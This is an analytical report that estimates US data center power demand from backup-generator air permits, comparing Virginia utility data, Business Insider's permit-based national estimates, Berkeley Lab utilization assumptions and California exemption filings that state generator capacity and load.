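PJM (2026) records a data center peak of 5,563 MW in July 2025 for the Dominion zone, the part of its grid that covers Northern and Central Virginia. Dominion's 4 GW and NOVEC's 1,387 MW make up about 5.4 GW of that, and smaller cooperatives account for most of the rest, so the utility figures are consistent with PJM's. The peak was 12% higher than PJM's forecast of 4,970 MW.

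JLARC's figure of 5,050 MW for the state's data centers is the utilities' August 2023 forecast of peak demand in 2024, not a measurement. Dominion and NOVEC together metered about 4.6 GW that year. The cooperative that serves Mecklenburg County would add perhaps 0.2 GW, judging by the 2025 figures.

A federal survey may eventually provide figures for individual sites. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration started a voluntary pilot with in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). The agency asks each company about at least one data center, which is too few for a regional total. It plans a mandatory survey after the pilots, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

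To compare demand with the permits, Loudoun's share of the demand has to be estimated, because the utilities' territories don't follow county lines. The low estimate is 80% of Dominion's demand and none of NOVEC's, and the high estimate adds all of NOVEC's. Generator capacity also has to be estimated where a source gives only the number of generators. DEQ's 2023 notice gives a typical Tier 2 generator's fuel use as 174 gallons an hour. At the 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour found at Boydton, that implies a capacity of about 2.5 MW, the same as the average for Loudoun's generators in 2025.

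| Area and date | Permitted generator capacity | Peak demand | Demand as a share of permitted capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun, early 2023 | 10.4 GW (4,151 × 2.5 MW) | 2.2–2.8 GW (in 2022) | 21–27% |
| Virginia, 2024 | 20 GW (8,000 × 2.5 MW) | 4.6 GW | 23% |
| Loudoun, September 2025 | 13.6 GW | 3.2–4.6 GW | 24–34% |
| Virginia, late 2025 | 22.5–27 GW (9,000–10,900 × 2.5 MW) | 5.6 GW | 20–25% |

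The Loudoun ranges assume that the county's share of Dominion's demand has stayed near 80%. That share may have fallen, because Dominion's customers have been expanding into other areas. The conclusion would still hold, because even if every data center in the Dominion zone were in Loudoun, the 2025 peak would be only 41% of the county's permitted capacity.

These percentages are not load ratios, because they use the sites' actual power draw instead of their maximum design draw, and they include generators that have not been installed.

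Insider's 60% is much too high as an estimate of current demand. Applied to Loudoun's 13.6 GW, it gives 8.2 GW, almost one and a half times the whole zone's 2025 peak. But Insider presented its 2.7 GW as what Amazon's sites would use once they were all running, and it took Dominion's 2022 total of 2.8 GW for all customers as a sign that the sites hadn't reached that level. If Amazon's sites were typical of the region, they were drawing about 1.2 GW. The spokesman who called the estimate inaccurate didn't say whether it was too high or too low.

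### Why demand is so far below the permitted capacity

JLARC gives two reasons why permitted generator capacity exceeds the capacity in operation: many sites haven't reached the full size their permits allow, and some of the generators are spares. A third reason is that data centers draw less power than they have contracted for.

The utilities' contracts can be used to estimate each part. NOVEC defines contracted capacity as the nameplate capacity of a building's electric service. Dominion requires customers to sign a service agreement before it switches on their power, so the sum of those agreements is roughly the capacity of the connected sites. For 2024, Blackwell's presentation shows 8,115 MW under such agreements. NOVEC had 2,347 megavolt-amperes under contract, which for data centers is nearly the same number of megawatts. The total is about 10.5 GW.

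| Virginia, 2024 | GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted generators | 20.0 | 8,000 × 2.5 MW |
| Spare generators | −4.0 | Assumed to be 20% of capacity |
| Sites and phases not yet connected | −5.5 | What is left over |
| **Contracted capacity of connected sites** | **10.5** | Dominion and NOVEC |
| Contracted capacity not in use at the peak | −5.8 | Contracts minus metered demand |
| **Metered peak demand** | **4.6** | Dominion and NOVEC |

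(The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

Spare generators are the smallest of the three causes of the gap. Operators told JLARC that 0 to 25% of their backup capacity is for redundancy, and at NorthTown, a planned site in San Jose, the difference between generator capacity and maximum demand was 21%. Even at 25%, spares would explain only 5 GW of a gap of more than 15 GW.

The estimate for unconnected sites and phases is the weakest, because it includes the errors in all the other estimates. It would be 9.5 GW if there were no spare generators, and 2.3 GW if the average generator statewide were 2 MW instead of 2.5 MW. Unconnected sites certainly exist. Insider found that a few of the Amazon data centers in the permits had apparently not broken ground, and others were probably still under construction.

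The unused contracted capacity is the best measured of the three, since it comes from contracts and meters and needs no assumption about generators. Dominion's customers used 44% of their contracted capacity in 2024. NOVEC's figures go back further:

| July | Contracted capacity (MVA) | Peak demand (MW) | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,131 | 432 | 38% |
| 2022 | 1,380 | 545 | 39% |
| 2023 | 1,794 | 808 | 45% |
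| 2024 | 2,347 | 1,050 | 45% |
| 2025 | 3,034 | 1,387 | 46% |

In an older Dominion chart, demand grew by about half as much as "ultimate capacity" between 2013 and 2022. That is closer to the other figures than the chart's 2022 ratio of 60% (2,767 MW of demand against 4,580 MW of capacity). The capacity line starts at 67 MW in 2013, when demand was already 462 MW, so it appears to leave out the sites connected earlier, which would make the 60% too high.

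Much of the unused capacity belongs to new buildings. According to NOVEC, a data center has little or no load when the utility first connects it and fills up over several years. Blackwell puts the time to fill at three to five years for cloud companies and five to seven for colocation companies, which lease space to tenants. Because this market is growing so fast, a large share of its buildings is always partly empty.

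Some of the capacity may never be used. PJM assumes that a data center will eventually use 70% of its final capacity, unless there is evidence for another figure, and will take at least three years to get there (*Large Load Adjustment Requests Summary*, 2025). If the sites connected in 2024 all reached 70%, they would draw 7.3 GW. About 2.7 GW of the unused 5.8 GW would then be load still to come, and the other 3.1 GW would remain unused. This split is only a rough guide because the 70% is a planning assumption.

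NOVEC reported that transmission limits, which it expected to end in early 2026, prevented several large customers in eastern Loudoun from using their full contracted capacity. Their metered demand in 2025 was therefore lower than what they wanted to draw.

Daily and seasonal swings in demand explain very little of the idle capacity. Blackwell puts the industry's load factor (average load divided by peak load) at about 90%, so most of the capacity that is idle at the peak is idle the rest of the time too. The meters can't show whether it is idle because racks are empty or because installed servers are drawing less than their maximum.

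The right ratio for a single site therefore depends heavily on its age. A finished and fully ramped data center with 20% spare generators, drawing 70% of its capacity, would peak at 56% of its generators' rating, close to Ren's 60%. A campus that opened last year could be at 10% with nothing wrong with its permit. The regional figure of about 25% averages both kinds of site, so it would be a poor estimate for either.

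### What the 7% emissions figure measures

JLARC also found that in 2023 the industry's generators emitted only 7% of the pollution that their permits allowed. This figure is almost unrelated to how much of their power capacity data centers use, because the generators are off while the grid is working. Most of the 2023 emissions came from maintenance tests.

The 7% figure is consistent with what operators told JLARC about testing. They typically run each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month, plus one longer test of one to four hours a year, for a total of 3 to 10 hours a year. Boydton's permit allows the equivalent of about 57 hours at full load, and 7% of that is 4 hours. An empty data center and a full one with the same generators and test schedule would report about the same emissions. The percentage also depends on the permit's limit. If DEQ had allowed half as many hours, the same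 tests would have come to 14%.

The Piedmont Environmental Council's appeal describes the finding as data centers using 7% of their "permitted capacity", with room to increase emissions by "an additional 93%". "Capacity" here means the emissions allowance, not the generators' megawatts. Emissions could grow by far more than 93%, because going from 7% of the allowance to all of it would multiply them by about fourteen.

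Emissions and fuel use do indicate a site's load when it runs on its generators for a long time. That happened in the summer of 2025, when a fire at a Loudoun substation forced data centers onto backup power. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* quotes a county supervisor as saying the generators had to run for four or five days. At 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, a data center drawing 50 MW for four days would burn roughly 336,000 gallons of diesel, so its load could be calculated from the fuel use and the hours.

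If the permits for those sites resemble Boydton's, the operators had to keep both figures on file. DEQ could use them to calculate how much power each site drew during the outage, without using the utility's meters or making assumptions about spare generators.

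## A national count built from permits: Business Insider's investigation

Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%*, from June 2026, extends to the whole country an approach the outlet had earlier tried on Amazon's sites in Virginia. Its reporters estimate that data centers with permits issued through 2025 will use between 224.3 and 358.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) of electricity a year if all of them come online. In the first edition, from 2025, they estimated 149.6 to 239.3 TWh for 1,240 existing or planned data centers.

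Each estimate combines a generator total from the permits with two assumed ratios, one for spare generators and one for the share of its power capacity a site uses on average. The ratios are much less certain than the total.

### Building the database

The reporters filed records requests with all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits of data centers' backup generators. They identified the facilities by the federal industry codes on the permits, then removed those that weren't data centers. Meta says it has 28 US data centers, not the 38 in the database, and that some of the others are offices. The reporters kept the offices because their permits carry data center codes and an office can have a generator for its own servers. The offices account for only 0.2% of Meta's estimated power use.

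The reporters then traced each applicant to its parent company, since developers often apply under another name. For example, the applicant for a site in Mesa, Arizona, is Platypus Development LLC, which the reporters link to Apple, citing a securities filing (*American Data Centers*, 2025). *American Data Centers*, a technical blog post, draws on the 2025 dataset, extracted from the code of the outlet's interactive map. Amazon had the most sites in that dataset, 177, followed by Digital Realty with 70. *The true cost of data centers*, the project's award entry on the Online Journalism Awards site, adds that the team checked its data against property records, utility filings, tax agreements and satellite images. Finally, the reporters added up the generator ratings at each site.

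Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) maps 1,416 data centers in 45 states and Washington, DC. These include the original 1,240 and another 176 in 34 states that received their first permits in 2025. No earlier year had as many new permits.

Other counts are much higher. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) uses a commercial directory and finds more than 3,000 operating data centers, with over 1,500 more in development. The counts probably differ partly because one permit can cover a whole campus. Amazon's planned site in Ridgeland, Mississippi, has 14 buildings. Small data centers may also be missing from the permit files. Equinix says it had 79 data centers built or under construction at the end of 2025, and the reporters found permits for 56. The permit count could also include closed data centers, because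 at least one site in the 2025 dataset has had no new permit since 1977.

These gaps affect the electricity total less than the count. The reporters attribute the vast majority of the estimated use to sites of 40 MW or more, and a site that large is unlikely to have backup generators without a permit.

### Working one site through the formula

The calculation has three steps:

facility power = 50% to 80% of nameplate generator capacity

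average load = 50% of facility power

annual electricity use = average load × 8,760 hours

The first two steps together put a site's average load at 25 to 40% of its generator capacity. For Apple's site in Mesa, the dataset gives these figures:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 249,715 hp | 249,715 hp |
| Converted to kilowatts | 186,212 kW | 186,212 kW |
| Facility power | 93,106 kW (50%) | 148,970 kW (80%) |
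| Average load | 46,553 kW | 74,485 kW |
| Annual electricity use | 0.408 TWh | 0.652 TWh |

The dataset labels the low estimate "2N" and the high one "N+1". A 2N site has a complete second set of generators, so its load is half the combined rating of all its generators. For N+1, 80% is right if a site needs four generators and has five. If it needed forty and had forty-one, its load would be 98% of the combined rating, so 80% is not an upper limit.

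The low end of the range, 50%, looks too low for many sites. The spare capacity that Virginia's operators reported to JLARC implies load ratios of 75 to 100%, and even Novva, which has double backup for its servers, put its ratio at almost 70%. California filings that list both a site's generators and its load allow a more direct test of the range.

The 186,212 kW in the Mesa record is the engines' mechanical output, not the generators' electrical output. At the 0.92 ratio of electrical to mechanical output typical of Boydton's generators, Mesa's electrical capacity would be about 171 MW, and the estimate would fall to between 0.375 and 0.600 TWh. Capacity could also be overstated by roughly 9% at any other site where the reporters converted horsepower this way.

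The other problem is the generator count. The reporter's notes list 69 engines:

- 57 of 5,646 hp
- 8 of 3,604 hp
- 2 of 2,206 hp
- 1 of 1,141 hp
- 1 of 762 hp

These add up to 356,969 hp, 43% more than the total in the dataset. With 38 of the largest engines instead of 57, the sum would be within 20 hp of that total. There would then be 50 engines, close to the 51 Tier 2 generators listed in the record. So the notes are more likely to be wrong than the total, but confirming this would require the permit.

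The estimate depends heavily on the ratio chosen. Columns left in the dataset show that the reporters also calculated Mesa's load at flat rates of 30, 50 and 60% of generator capacity. The 60% rate, which Shaolei Ren had suggested for Amazon's sites in Virginia, would give 0.98 TWh a year. The published method gives a range that is between a third and nearly three-fifths lower.

### The generator totals behind the ranges

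Running the formula backwards gives the national generator capacity, which the articles don't state:

| Permits issued through | Annual use (TWh) | Average load (GW) | Facility power (GW) | Generator capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, low | 149.6 | 17.1 | 34.2 | 68.3 |
| 2024, high | 239.3 | 27.3 | 54.6 | 68.3 |
| 2025, low | 224.3 | 25.6 | 51.2 | 102.4 |
| 2025, high | 358.8 | 41.0 | 81.9 | 102.4 |

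Both ends of each range imply the same total generator capacity, about 68 GW in the first edition and 102 GW in the second, so the width of the range comes entirely from the assumption about spare generators. Business Insider attributes the range to differences in how data centers use their servers, cooling and other infrastructure, but the formula uses 50% utilization throughout.

Total generator capacity grew by 34 GW in a year. If all of that growth were at the 176 new sites, they would average 194 MW each, compared with 55 MW for the earlier 1,240. Some of the growth probably comes from expansions of older sites, so the real average is likely lower. But a few of the new sites are very large. The reporters estimate annual electricity use of 1.9 to 3 TWh for a QTS campus near Eagle Mountain, Utah, which implies about 860 MW of generators.

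The "50%" in the headline is the growth in what developers have permission to build. Electricity use will rise only as they build the sites and fill them with servers.

### Where the 50% utilization figure comes from

The assumption that a site draws half of its facility power on average goes back to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which studies data center energy use for the US Department of Energy. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. They converted this energy to 74 to 132 GW of capacity by assuming "an average capacity utilization rate of 50%", which they had not measured. The reporters use the same rate to convert capacity to energy.

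In the laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) clarify that the 50% is a share of grid interconnection capacity, the most power a data center requests from its utility, which includes a margin above what the site needs. They describe current utilization as "not well documented" and attribute the estimate of about 50% to redundancy requirements and maintenance.

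The permit method already excludes spare generators in its first step. If the 50% also reflects redundancy, the formula may subtract part of that redundancy twice, which would make the estimate for a finished site too low.

The 50% assumption can be checked against metered demand in Virginia. Data centers there drew 44% of their contracted capacity at the 2024 peak, which corresponds to an average of about 40%, but many of the buildings were still filling up. PJM's planning figure of 70% for a fully ramped site corresponds to an average near 63%. The 50% assumption therefore falls between the averages for a fast-growing market and a mature one. The 63% figure is arguably the better comparison, because the national estimate is meant to describe permitted sites once they are online.

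The research group Epoch AI uses 71% for AI data centers in a cost estimate. That figure is the average of four estimates collected by Tyler Norris. Using 71% for every site in the permit formula would raise the 2025 range to 318–509 TWh.

But AI sites differ according to what their servers do. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models run at 80% of their computing capability, while servers running finished models for users, known as inference, will run at only 20% by 2030. The laboratory's earlier report used 40% for inference, but industry experts said that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, leaving many idle at other times.

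An idle server still uses electricity, which Smith and colleagues include as follows:

average power = active power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

They set idle power at 20% of a server's rated power. If an active server drew its full rating, a training server would average 84% of that rating and an inference server 36%. At their expected mix for 2030, with about a fifth of AI server power going to training, the average would be 46%. Active servers often draw less than their rating, so these percentages are somewhat high.

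Idle power is uncertain, and some experts told the laboratory that it could reach half of rated power in AI data centers, which would raise the inference figure from 36% to 60%. An inference site could therefore run above or below the 50% assumption, while a training campus probably runs well above it. The generator list doesn't show whether a site is used for training or inference.

### The companies' objections

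Amazon called the method misleading because it produces a range of estimates, but a single figure would hide the uncertainty. The range is too narrow. If utilization could be anywhere from Virginia's 40% to Epoch AI's 71%, the 2025 total would run from 179 to 509 TWh.

QTS said it currently uses less electricity than the estimates show. The reporters answered that their figures project future use. Virginia's data support QTS on current use, because the state's data centers drew power equal to about 21% of their permitted generator capacity on average in 2024, below the reporters' range of 25 to 40%. The projection may still be right, but the estimate for a single site isn't a measure of its present consumption.

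Microsoft said it was working with utilities to plan its energy use and invest in the grid, which doesn't address the estimates. None of the three companies' published responses includes a figure for the company's own consumption.

Business Insider says it developed the calculation in close consultation with industry and academic experts. The reporters call their total "certainly an undercount" because some permits have redacted ratings and some developers are building power plants instead of installing backup generators, which leaves those sites understated in the data or missing from it. The national total could still be too high if developers abandon enough of the other permitted sites or leave them partly empty.

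### Comparison with national demand

Berkeley Lab's estimates make a good comparison because they don't use permits. The researchers start from shipments of servers and other equipment, estimate how much power each type draws, and add cooling and other overhead.

| Source | Period | Electricity use (TWh) | Average load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues | 2023 | 176 | 20 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 | 22 |
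| EPRI | About 2025 | 168–210 | 19–24 |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 | 29 |
| Business Insider | Permits through 2024, all online | 149.6–239.3 | 17–27 |
| Business Insider | Permits through 2025, all online | 224.3–358.8 | 26–41 |

The EPRI row combines two sources. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, puts data centers' share of US electricity use at about 4–5%. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* puts total US demand for 2025 at 4,195 TWh. The think tank's figure of 256 TWh, about 6% of US electricity, comes from E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

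The midpoint of the first permit estimate is 194 TWh, almost exactly Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024. The agreement is partly coincidence, since the two figures cover different things. The permit estimate includes sites that developers hadn't finished or even started. Berkeley Lab counts only equipment in operation, but it includes server closets and small server rooms that would rarely appear in the permit files.

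Virginia's figures suggest how these differences might cancel out. If data centers nationwide had drawn 21% of their permitted generator capacity in 2024, as Virginia's did, the 68 GW of generators would correspond to about 125 TWh. The other 67 TWh in Berkeley Lab's estimate would have to come from facilities missing from the database, or from sites that drew a larger share of their permitted capacity than Virginia's. Both are plausible, and the national figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

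For 2026, only a projection is available for comparison. Smith and colleagues expect demand of 464 TWh in 2028 in their main scenario. Steady growth from 2024 to that level would mean about 240 TWh in 2025 and 300 TWh in 2026, close to the 292 TWh midpoint of the second permit estimate. Demand would then pass the top of the permit range in 2027. That would put the permitted sites only a year or two ahead of national demand, which seems a short lead for campuses that take years to fill. Either the permit formula underestimates demand at finished sites, or much of the growth will come from sites that have newer permits or no permits in the database.

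S&P Global reports a much larger number, 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025, up 25% in a year. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out. But an average load of 64.4 GW would use 564 TWh a year, or 13% of all US electricity, so the figure is probably closer to a measure of capacity. As a capacity figure, it falls within the 51 to 82 GW of facility power that the permits imply through 2025, though the match is loose because S&P Global counts power already supplied and the permits include future sites.

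### Other national uses of the permits

The energy data company Cleanview uses permits to find projects rather than to estimate their electricity use. Its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes searching hundreds of state and local environmental files, then looking for more projects on developers' websites, in investor presentations and in local news. In a Texas database, Cleanview's staff found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. Investor documents often stated the exact capacity and timing of each phase, which a generator list can't show.

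Construction Dive (2026) reports that Cleanview's count of planned projects rose by 203% between March 16 and August 24, 2026, and its count of operating ones rose by 124%. The number of operating data centers in the country can't have more than doubled in five months, so much of the increase must come from Cleanview finding sites that already existed.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) estimates that there is more than 35 GW of "unused backup generation" nationwide. That is about a third of the 102 GW that the permits imply for data centers alone, even though the order also covers other major facilities.

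The two numbers may measure different things. Many permitted generators aren't installed yet, and when a data center switches to its own generators, demand on the grid falls only by the amount the site was drawing, however large the generators are. Data centers draw an average of between 20 and 30 GW nationally, so 35 GW would be a reasonable estimate of the relief available from all facilities with backup power, but a poor guide to how many generators they own.

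## California filings that state both generators and load

Developers of large data centers in California state both facility power and generator capacity for the same building, so the ratio between them can be calculated. Business Insider assumed that facility power is 50 to 80% of generator capacity.

California filings state both generators and load because of the state's power plant law. The California Energy Commission's *Data Centers* explains that the agency licenses thermal power plants (plants that make electricity from heat) of 50 MW or more. It doesn't license data centers themselves, but it counts all the diesel generators at a data center as one plant. If the generators total between 50 and 100 MW, the developer can apply for a Small Power Plant Exemption and get its permits from the city and the local air agency instead.

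To grant an exemption, the Commission must find that the plant's generating capacity is at most 100 MW and that the project won't substantially harm the environment or energy resources. It measures that capacity by the most electricity the building can use, so applicants have to state the load as well as the generators. The Commission's engineers review the load figure because the exemption depends on it. These filings are therefore probably the best public evidence of how generator capacity relates to facility power.

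### The load ratio at ten sites

The capacities below include the small "house" or life-safety generators that power offices, alarms and fire pumps. The filing years come from the case numbers.

| Site | Filed | Generators | Nameplate generator capacity (MW) | Stated maximum load (MW) | Load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks South | 2020 | 36 × 3.25 MW, 3 × 0.5 MW | 118.5 | 99 | 0.84 |
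| RB Inyokern | 2026 | 40 × 3 MW | 120 | 99 | 0.83 |
| Walsh | 2019 | 32 × 3 MW, 1 × 2 MW | 98 | 80 | 0.82 |
| Sequoia | 2019 | 54 × 2.25 MW | 121.5 | 96.5 | 0.79 |
| CA3 | 2021 | 44 × 2.75 MW | 121 | 96 | 0.79 |
| NorthTown | 2025 | 40 × 3 MW, 2 × 1.75 MW | 123.5 | 97.3 | 0.79 |
| McLaren | 2017 | 47 × 2.75 MW, 3 × 0.6 MW | 131.05 | 98.67 | 0.75 |
| Bowers | 2022 | 32 × 3 MW | 96 | 72 | 0.75 |
| Mission College | 2019 | 43 × 2.5 MW, 2 × 0.6 MW | 108.7 | 78.1 | 0.72 |
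| Laurelwood | 2019 | 56 × 3 MW | 168 | 99 | 0.59 |

The median is 0.79, and nine of the ten sites fall between 0.72 and 0.84. Capital & Main's *As California AI Data Centers Grow, So Does Dirty Energy* counts 13 exemptions for data centers since 2017, 11 of them in Santa Clara and San Jose. The table has eight exempted projects and two still under review, NorthTown and RB Inyokern. For NorthTown, the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2026) gives the same generators and load as the 2025 application. The commission places RB Inyokern in Kern County, far from Silicon Valley.

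The filings state load in two ways. For CA3, Walsh, Laurelwood, Great Oaks South and NorthTown, they give the maximum load of the whole data center, including cooling. For the other five, they give the most backup power that the generators would supply. The Commission treats the two as the same quantity, but the backup figure is slightly weaker evidence of the building's load.

The California Energy Commission's project pages use "capacity" for both total generator rating and load. The Commission lists 98 MW for Walsh, the sum of its generator ratings, and 96 MW for CA3, its load. Walsh therefore looks like the larger site, although it is the smaller one.

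The table omits one exempted project because the California Energy Commission's *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for Martin Backup Generating Facility* (2024) gives a figure of 96 MW but no number of generators.

Applying the median ratio to Boydton's 408 MW of generators gives a facility power of about 322 MW, and applying the range of the nine closest sites gives 293 to 341 MW. But at least six of the California projects are buildings for tenants, and Microsoft may not install spare generators in the same proportion for its own servers.

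### How the spares determine the ratio

DayZen describes NorthTown's backup system in the most detail. Each hall of servers has five 3 MW generators, any four of which can power the hall, an arrangement called "5-to-make-4". In a power cut, all five start and each runs at up to about 80% of its rating. If one fails, the other four take over its load. The five generators have a combined rating of 15 MW, but the hall's load is limited to the 12 MW that four can supply, so the load ratio is at most 0.80.

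The usable capacity of NorthTown's large generators depends on how many of them share a spare. One generator in each group of five is a spare, which leaves 96 MW. Applying Virginia's "n+2" label would count only two spares in total and overstate usable capacity as 114 MW.

CA3 has the same arrangement, according to the California Energy Commission's *CA3 Backup Generating Facility Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2022). Its sixteen server suites are grouped in pairs, and each pair has five generators, one of which is a spare. Eight of the forty data center generators are therefore spares, as are two of the four house generators. The spares are the same kind of machine as the others, and any generator can take either role, so a reader can't identify the spares from an equipment list like Boydton's.

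Without the ten spares, CA3's remaining 34 generators have a combined rating of 93.5 MW, 2.5 MW less than the stated maximum load. Calculating the load from the number of spares would therefore have slightly underestimated it. The shortfall would matter only if every group lost a generator while the building was full on the hottest day. According to the report, generators in other groups could also raise their output to help.

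The same calculation works exactly for Walsh. The design combines 5-to-make-4 groups with 6-to-make-5 groups, in which five generators carry the load and the sixth is a spare. The only way to divide 32 generators into groups of these sizes is four groups of five and two groups of six. With one spare per group, that leaves 26 working generators, which supply 78 MW. Adding the 2 MW generator for the administrative building gives 80 MW, the stated maximum load. The larger groups need proportionally fewer spares, which helps explain why Walsh's ratio is above 0.80.

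Great Oaks South has the highest ratio. Each of its three buildings has its own twelve large generators, according to the California Energy Commission's *Great Oaks South Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (2021). If the 99 MW load is divided evenly, each building needs 33 MW, which eleven generators can supply, leaving only one spare.

A lower ratio means more spare generators. The California Energy Commission's *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for Bowers Backup Generating Facility* (2023) describes 32 generators of 3 MW supplying up to 72 MW. Twenty-four of them could supply that much, so one in four is a spare. Based on the commission's figures for Mission College, 32 of the 43 large generators could carry the full 78.1 MW, leaving eleven spares. Sequoia would also have eleven spares, based on the 2.25 MW rating in the commission's *Small Power Plant Exemption for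 the Sequoia Backup Generating Facility* (2021) and the 96.5 MW listed on the commission's project page.

Laurelwood is the outlier. *Laurelwood Data Center*, an entry in CEQAnet, the state's environmental review database, lists 56 generators of 3 MW each for a 99 MW load. Thirty-three generators could carry that load, leaving 23 surplus. The developer may have planned nearly a full second set, or smaller groups of generators with a spare in each.

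The same entry shows how an air permit can give a much lower figure than the state file. A later notice in the entry reports approval to build only generators S-1 through S-21. If each number stands for one 3 MW generator, that approval covers 63 MW, well below the building's stated load. Applying the median ratio to this permit alone would give an estimated load of about 50 MW, half the design figure. The developer may have been building in phases.

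### Peak and continuous ratings

A diesel generator has a peak rating, which it can sustain for a limited time, and a lower continuous one. The table of load ratios uses the peak ratings. Three of the filings give both, including the one that the California Energy Commission summarizes for McLaren:

| Site | Peak rating of large generators (MW) | Continuous rating (MW) | All generators at continuous rating (MW) | Stated load (MW) | Ratio at continuous rating |
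|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA3 | 2.75 | 2.2 | 96.8 | 96 | 0.99 |
| Great Oaks South | 3.25 | 2.5 | 91.5 | 99 | 1.08 |
| McLaren | 2.75 | 1.93 | 92.5 | 98.67 | 1.07 |

(The small generators at the last two sites have only one stated rating, which the totals use.)

The generators at Great Oaks South and McLaren couldn't carry the stated load at their continuous ratings, even if all of them ran. The developers must be relying on the peak rating, which is reasonable for equipment that runs for a few hours in a rare power cut.

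Applying the 0.79 ratio to continuous ratings would underestimate the load at these three sites by 20 to 27%, so anyone using the ratio with an air permit should check which rating the permit lists.

### How California defines a backup fleet's capacity

If the Commission added up the generators' peak ratings, eight of the ten projects would exceed 100 MW and couldn't get an exemption. Its staff explain in an appendix to the CA3 report why they use the load instead.

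The staff first treat the 44 generators as a single plant, because they share a site, an owner, utilities and the switch that starts them. State regulations define generating capacity by equipment rating only for turbines, and these generators use piston engines. The staff also think a rule made for ordinary power plants would be wrong here. The grid can absorb almost anything an ordinary plant produces, so the plant's equipment sets the limit. A data center's backup generators are connected only to the building and can't produce more power than it consumes. Any surplus would cause breakers to disconnect the generators or would damage equipment.

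According to the California Energy Commission, the wiring, breakers and cooling equipment limit the CA3 building to 96 MW. To exceed that, the owner would have to redesign the building with more room for servers, more cooling and more batteries, which the Commission's staff consider unlikely.

The commissioners had reached the same result for Great Oaks South a month earlier, but for different reasons. They decided that the principles of the turbine rule do apply to diesel engines. Under that rule, an operator's choice to run a plant at lower output doesn't reduce its capacity. The commissioners reasoned that a permanent physical limit does reduce it, and that it makes no practical difference whether the limit is in the generators, the circuit or the building they serve.

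Under the California Energy Commission's conditions for Great Oaks South, the owner may not change the data center in a way that raises its demand above 99 MW, and may not send the generators' power anywhere else without written approval. The commission's *Application for Small Power Plant Exemption for the Laurelwood Data Center* (2020) has similar conditions.

This makes the load figure at those two sites stronger evidence than the generator ratings at Boydton, which are for information only. The later orders for Bowers and Martin include a finding that capacity will not exceed 100 MW, but they don't state such a condition. Even at Great Oaks South, the condition doesn't require the owner to report metered demand, so the state might not notice a breach.

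Opponents have done little to test the argument. Robert Sarvey, an intervenor in the Great Oaks South case, disputed the analysis of air quality, greenhouse gases and project alternatives, but capacity was not a contested issue. At Laurelwood, the 99 MW was the applicant's own calculation, according to the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Prehearing Conference, Evidentiary Hearing, Scheduling Order, and Further Orders* (2019).

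Developers have objected that the generators shouldn't count as a power plant. NorthTown's developer points out that its generators can run independently and can't send power off the site. It applied for an exemption but reserved the right to dispute the Commission's authority. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 858* (2020) would have narrowed the legal definition of a thermal power plant to address data centers' backup generators. The Commission has continued to review these generators.

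Maryland regulators have used the sum of the generators' ratings. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 90830 Provisional Order on Rehearing* describes 168 generators proposed by the data center company Aligned as the equivalent of a 504 MW diesel plant, or 3 MW each. The total is far above a 70 MW exemption limit in Maryland law. The order notes that the generators could all run at once, although they would have no connection to the grid.

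The two states differ more on the law than on the engineering. All of CA3's generators also start in a power cut, but they share the load, so they never all run at full output. California's definition is more useful for estimating a data center's power. The number of engines that can run at once also matters for air pollution, and Maryland's air regulator said it would assess all 504 MW together.

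California's result may not always depend on the load argument. At their continuous ratings, the generators at each of CA3, Great Oaks South and McLaren total less than 100 MW. The turbine rule refers to the highest output "on a continuous basis", so the commissioners could perhaps have used those ratings instead.

### The effect of the 100 MW ceiling

Seven of the ten stated loads are between 96 and 99 MW, and so is Martin's. Projects over 100 MW can't use the exemption and must go through the Commission's full licensing process, so developers have a strong incentive to stay just below that limit. Some projects are well under it. CEQAnet's *STACK Trade Zone Park* describes a 91 MW backup plant in San Jose, and Longman (2025), in *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for STACK SVY03A Data Center Campus*, describes one of 67.2 MW in Hayward.

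The California Legislature's *SB1298* would have raised the limit by letting the Commission exempt backup plants for data centers of up to 200 MW, a figure later reduced to 150 MW. An association of Silicon Valley companies sponsored the bill, which stalled in 2024, according to Capital & Main.

Most developers probably responded to the limit by designing smaller buildings, but some could have understated the load of a larger one, which would make the load ratio too low. If that were common, sites near the limit should have lower ratios than the rest. The seven sites at 96 MW or more average 0.77, and the three smaller ones average 0.76. This shows no sign of a large bias, though three smaller sites are too few to rule out a modest one.

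Laurelwood is the only site whose generator capacity could suggest a load above the limit. At the median ratio of generator capacity to load, its 168 MW of generators would correspond to a load of about 133 MW. But extra spare generators would explain the figures equally well, and the conditions of its exemption bar the owner from raising demand above 99 MW.

The ceiling also limits what these ratios can be used for. Capital & Main reported in 2025 that no data center operating in California used more than 100 MW. The table therefore contains no site a third as large as Boydton. Applying its ratios to a campus of several hundred megawatts means assuming that larger sites group their generators the same way.

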